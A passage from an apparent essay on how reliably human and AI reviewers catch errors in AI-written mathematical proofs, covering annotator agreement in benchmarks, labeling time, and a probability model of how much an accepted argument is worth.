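Competition mathematics gives similar results. In *ProcessBench* (2024), at least three people looked for the first error in each AI-written solution. The first three agreed on 66.7 percent of flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 47.8 percent of flawed solutions to the hardest competition problems. For sound solutions, the figures were 95.9 and 80.1 percent.

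Some studies report higher agreement, but under easier conditions:

- In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two people agreed on the position of the error more than 95 percent of the time, but only on traces that two AI models had already labeled the same way.
- In *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians agreed on 84.7 percent of steps, but both had seen the same proposed labels, and the figure includes every sound step.
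- Sun and colleagues' annotators read one another's reasons, for up to two rounds, when they disagreed. All three then agreed on 72 to 92 percent of the solutions, depending on the field, after the team had discarded about 15 percent of the solutions.

Discarding disputed cases gives cleaner labels but removes the cases that experts find hard, as happened when Barkallah and colleagues built their test from First Proof's reports. If disputed cases are kept, somebody has to decide their labels. In Yeadon's team the lead author did this, for 42 of the 237 traces. These included 16 of the 24 traces that reached a right answer through a flawed argument, where the label matters most because the answer doesn't reveal the error.

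Good labels also take a long time to produce. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), most of whom had advanced training in mathematics, needed more than 500 hours to label AI-written competition proofs, even with official solutions to consult. Barkallah and colleagues put the number of proofs at 200, which works out to an average of more than two and a half hours each. For research papers, Barkallah and colleagues relied on corrections that the papers' authors had announced. This takes less time, but it misses any error the author didn't know about or didn't mention.

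### How much is an accepted argument worth?

Suppose that a share p of arguments is flawed, and that a reader catches each flaw with probability d and accepts every sound argument. The chance that an accepted argument is sound is then

(1 − p) / (1 − p + p(1 − d)).

The numerator is the share of arguments that are sound, and the denominator is that share plus the share that are flawed but accepted by the reader.

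If a third of 300 arguments are flawed, as in Bergman's reviews, a reader who catches half of all flaws accepts 200 sound arguments and 50 flawed ones, so 80 percent of the accepted arguments are sound. If four-fifths are flawed, the same reader accepts 60 sound arguments and 120 flawed ones, so only 33 percent are sound. The reader would have to catch about 94 percent of the flaws to get back to 80 percent.

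Much of the value of a referee's approval therefore depends on the author's reliability. Mathematicians mostly submit proofs that are sound or nearly so, and a reader who checks a less reliable writer's proofs just as carefully will end up believing more false claims. AI's record on hard problems falls between those of these two kinds of writer. In First Proof's second batch, 22 of 39 solutions failed, and 107 of Yeadon and colleagues' 237 traces contained an error.

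A second reader helps if the two miss different flaws. If each catches half of all flaws, independently of the other, and an argument must pass both, only a quarter of the flawed arguments get through. The share of accepted arguments that are sound then rises to 89 percent when a third of all arguments are flawed, and to 50 percent when four-fifths are.

But readers may have the same blind spots. Suppose 40 percent of flaws are invisible to everyone, and each reader catches five-sixths of the rest. Each reader still catches half of all flaws, as before, but a second reader adds little and later readers add almost nothing, because most of the flaws the first reader misses are invisible to the others too.

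| Who has accepted the argument | Sound, if a third are flawed | Sound, if four-fifths are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 20% |
| One reader who catches half of the flaws | 80% | 33% |
| Two such readers, independent | 89% | 50% |
| Two or more such readers with the same blind spots | 83% | 38% |
| A reader like those Palod and colleagues gave a full trace | 73% | 26% |
| A reader like those Lim and colleagues gave plain steps | 98% | 84% |

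The last two rows use the measured rates, including how often readers rejected sound work. For Lim and colleagues' readers, these rows count every error a reader failed to locate as accepted. On a hard problem, a reader's acceptance of an answer after reading the full trace raises the probability that the answer is right by only about six percentage points.

The mathematician Najib Idrissi asks two or three AI models to find mistakes in promising arguments, then reads the arguments himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he says the models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. People and AI models can also miss the same mistake. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a 50-year-old problem in number theory.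 Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had both missed it.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Of the 107 flawed traces in Yeadon and colleagues' collection, 24 reached the right answer. *One-Sided Verification* reports mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, but every paper's main conclusions held after revision.

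Assuming that a fifth of an AI's attempts are sound is too optimistic for open problems, where the share may be far lower. If only one argument in 100 is sound, a reader who catches half of the flawed arguments will pass on about 50 of them with each sound one, and the next reader has to check them all.
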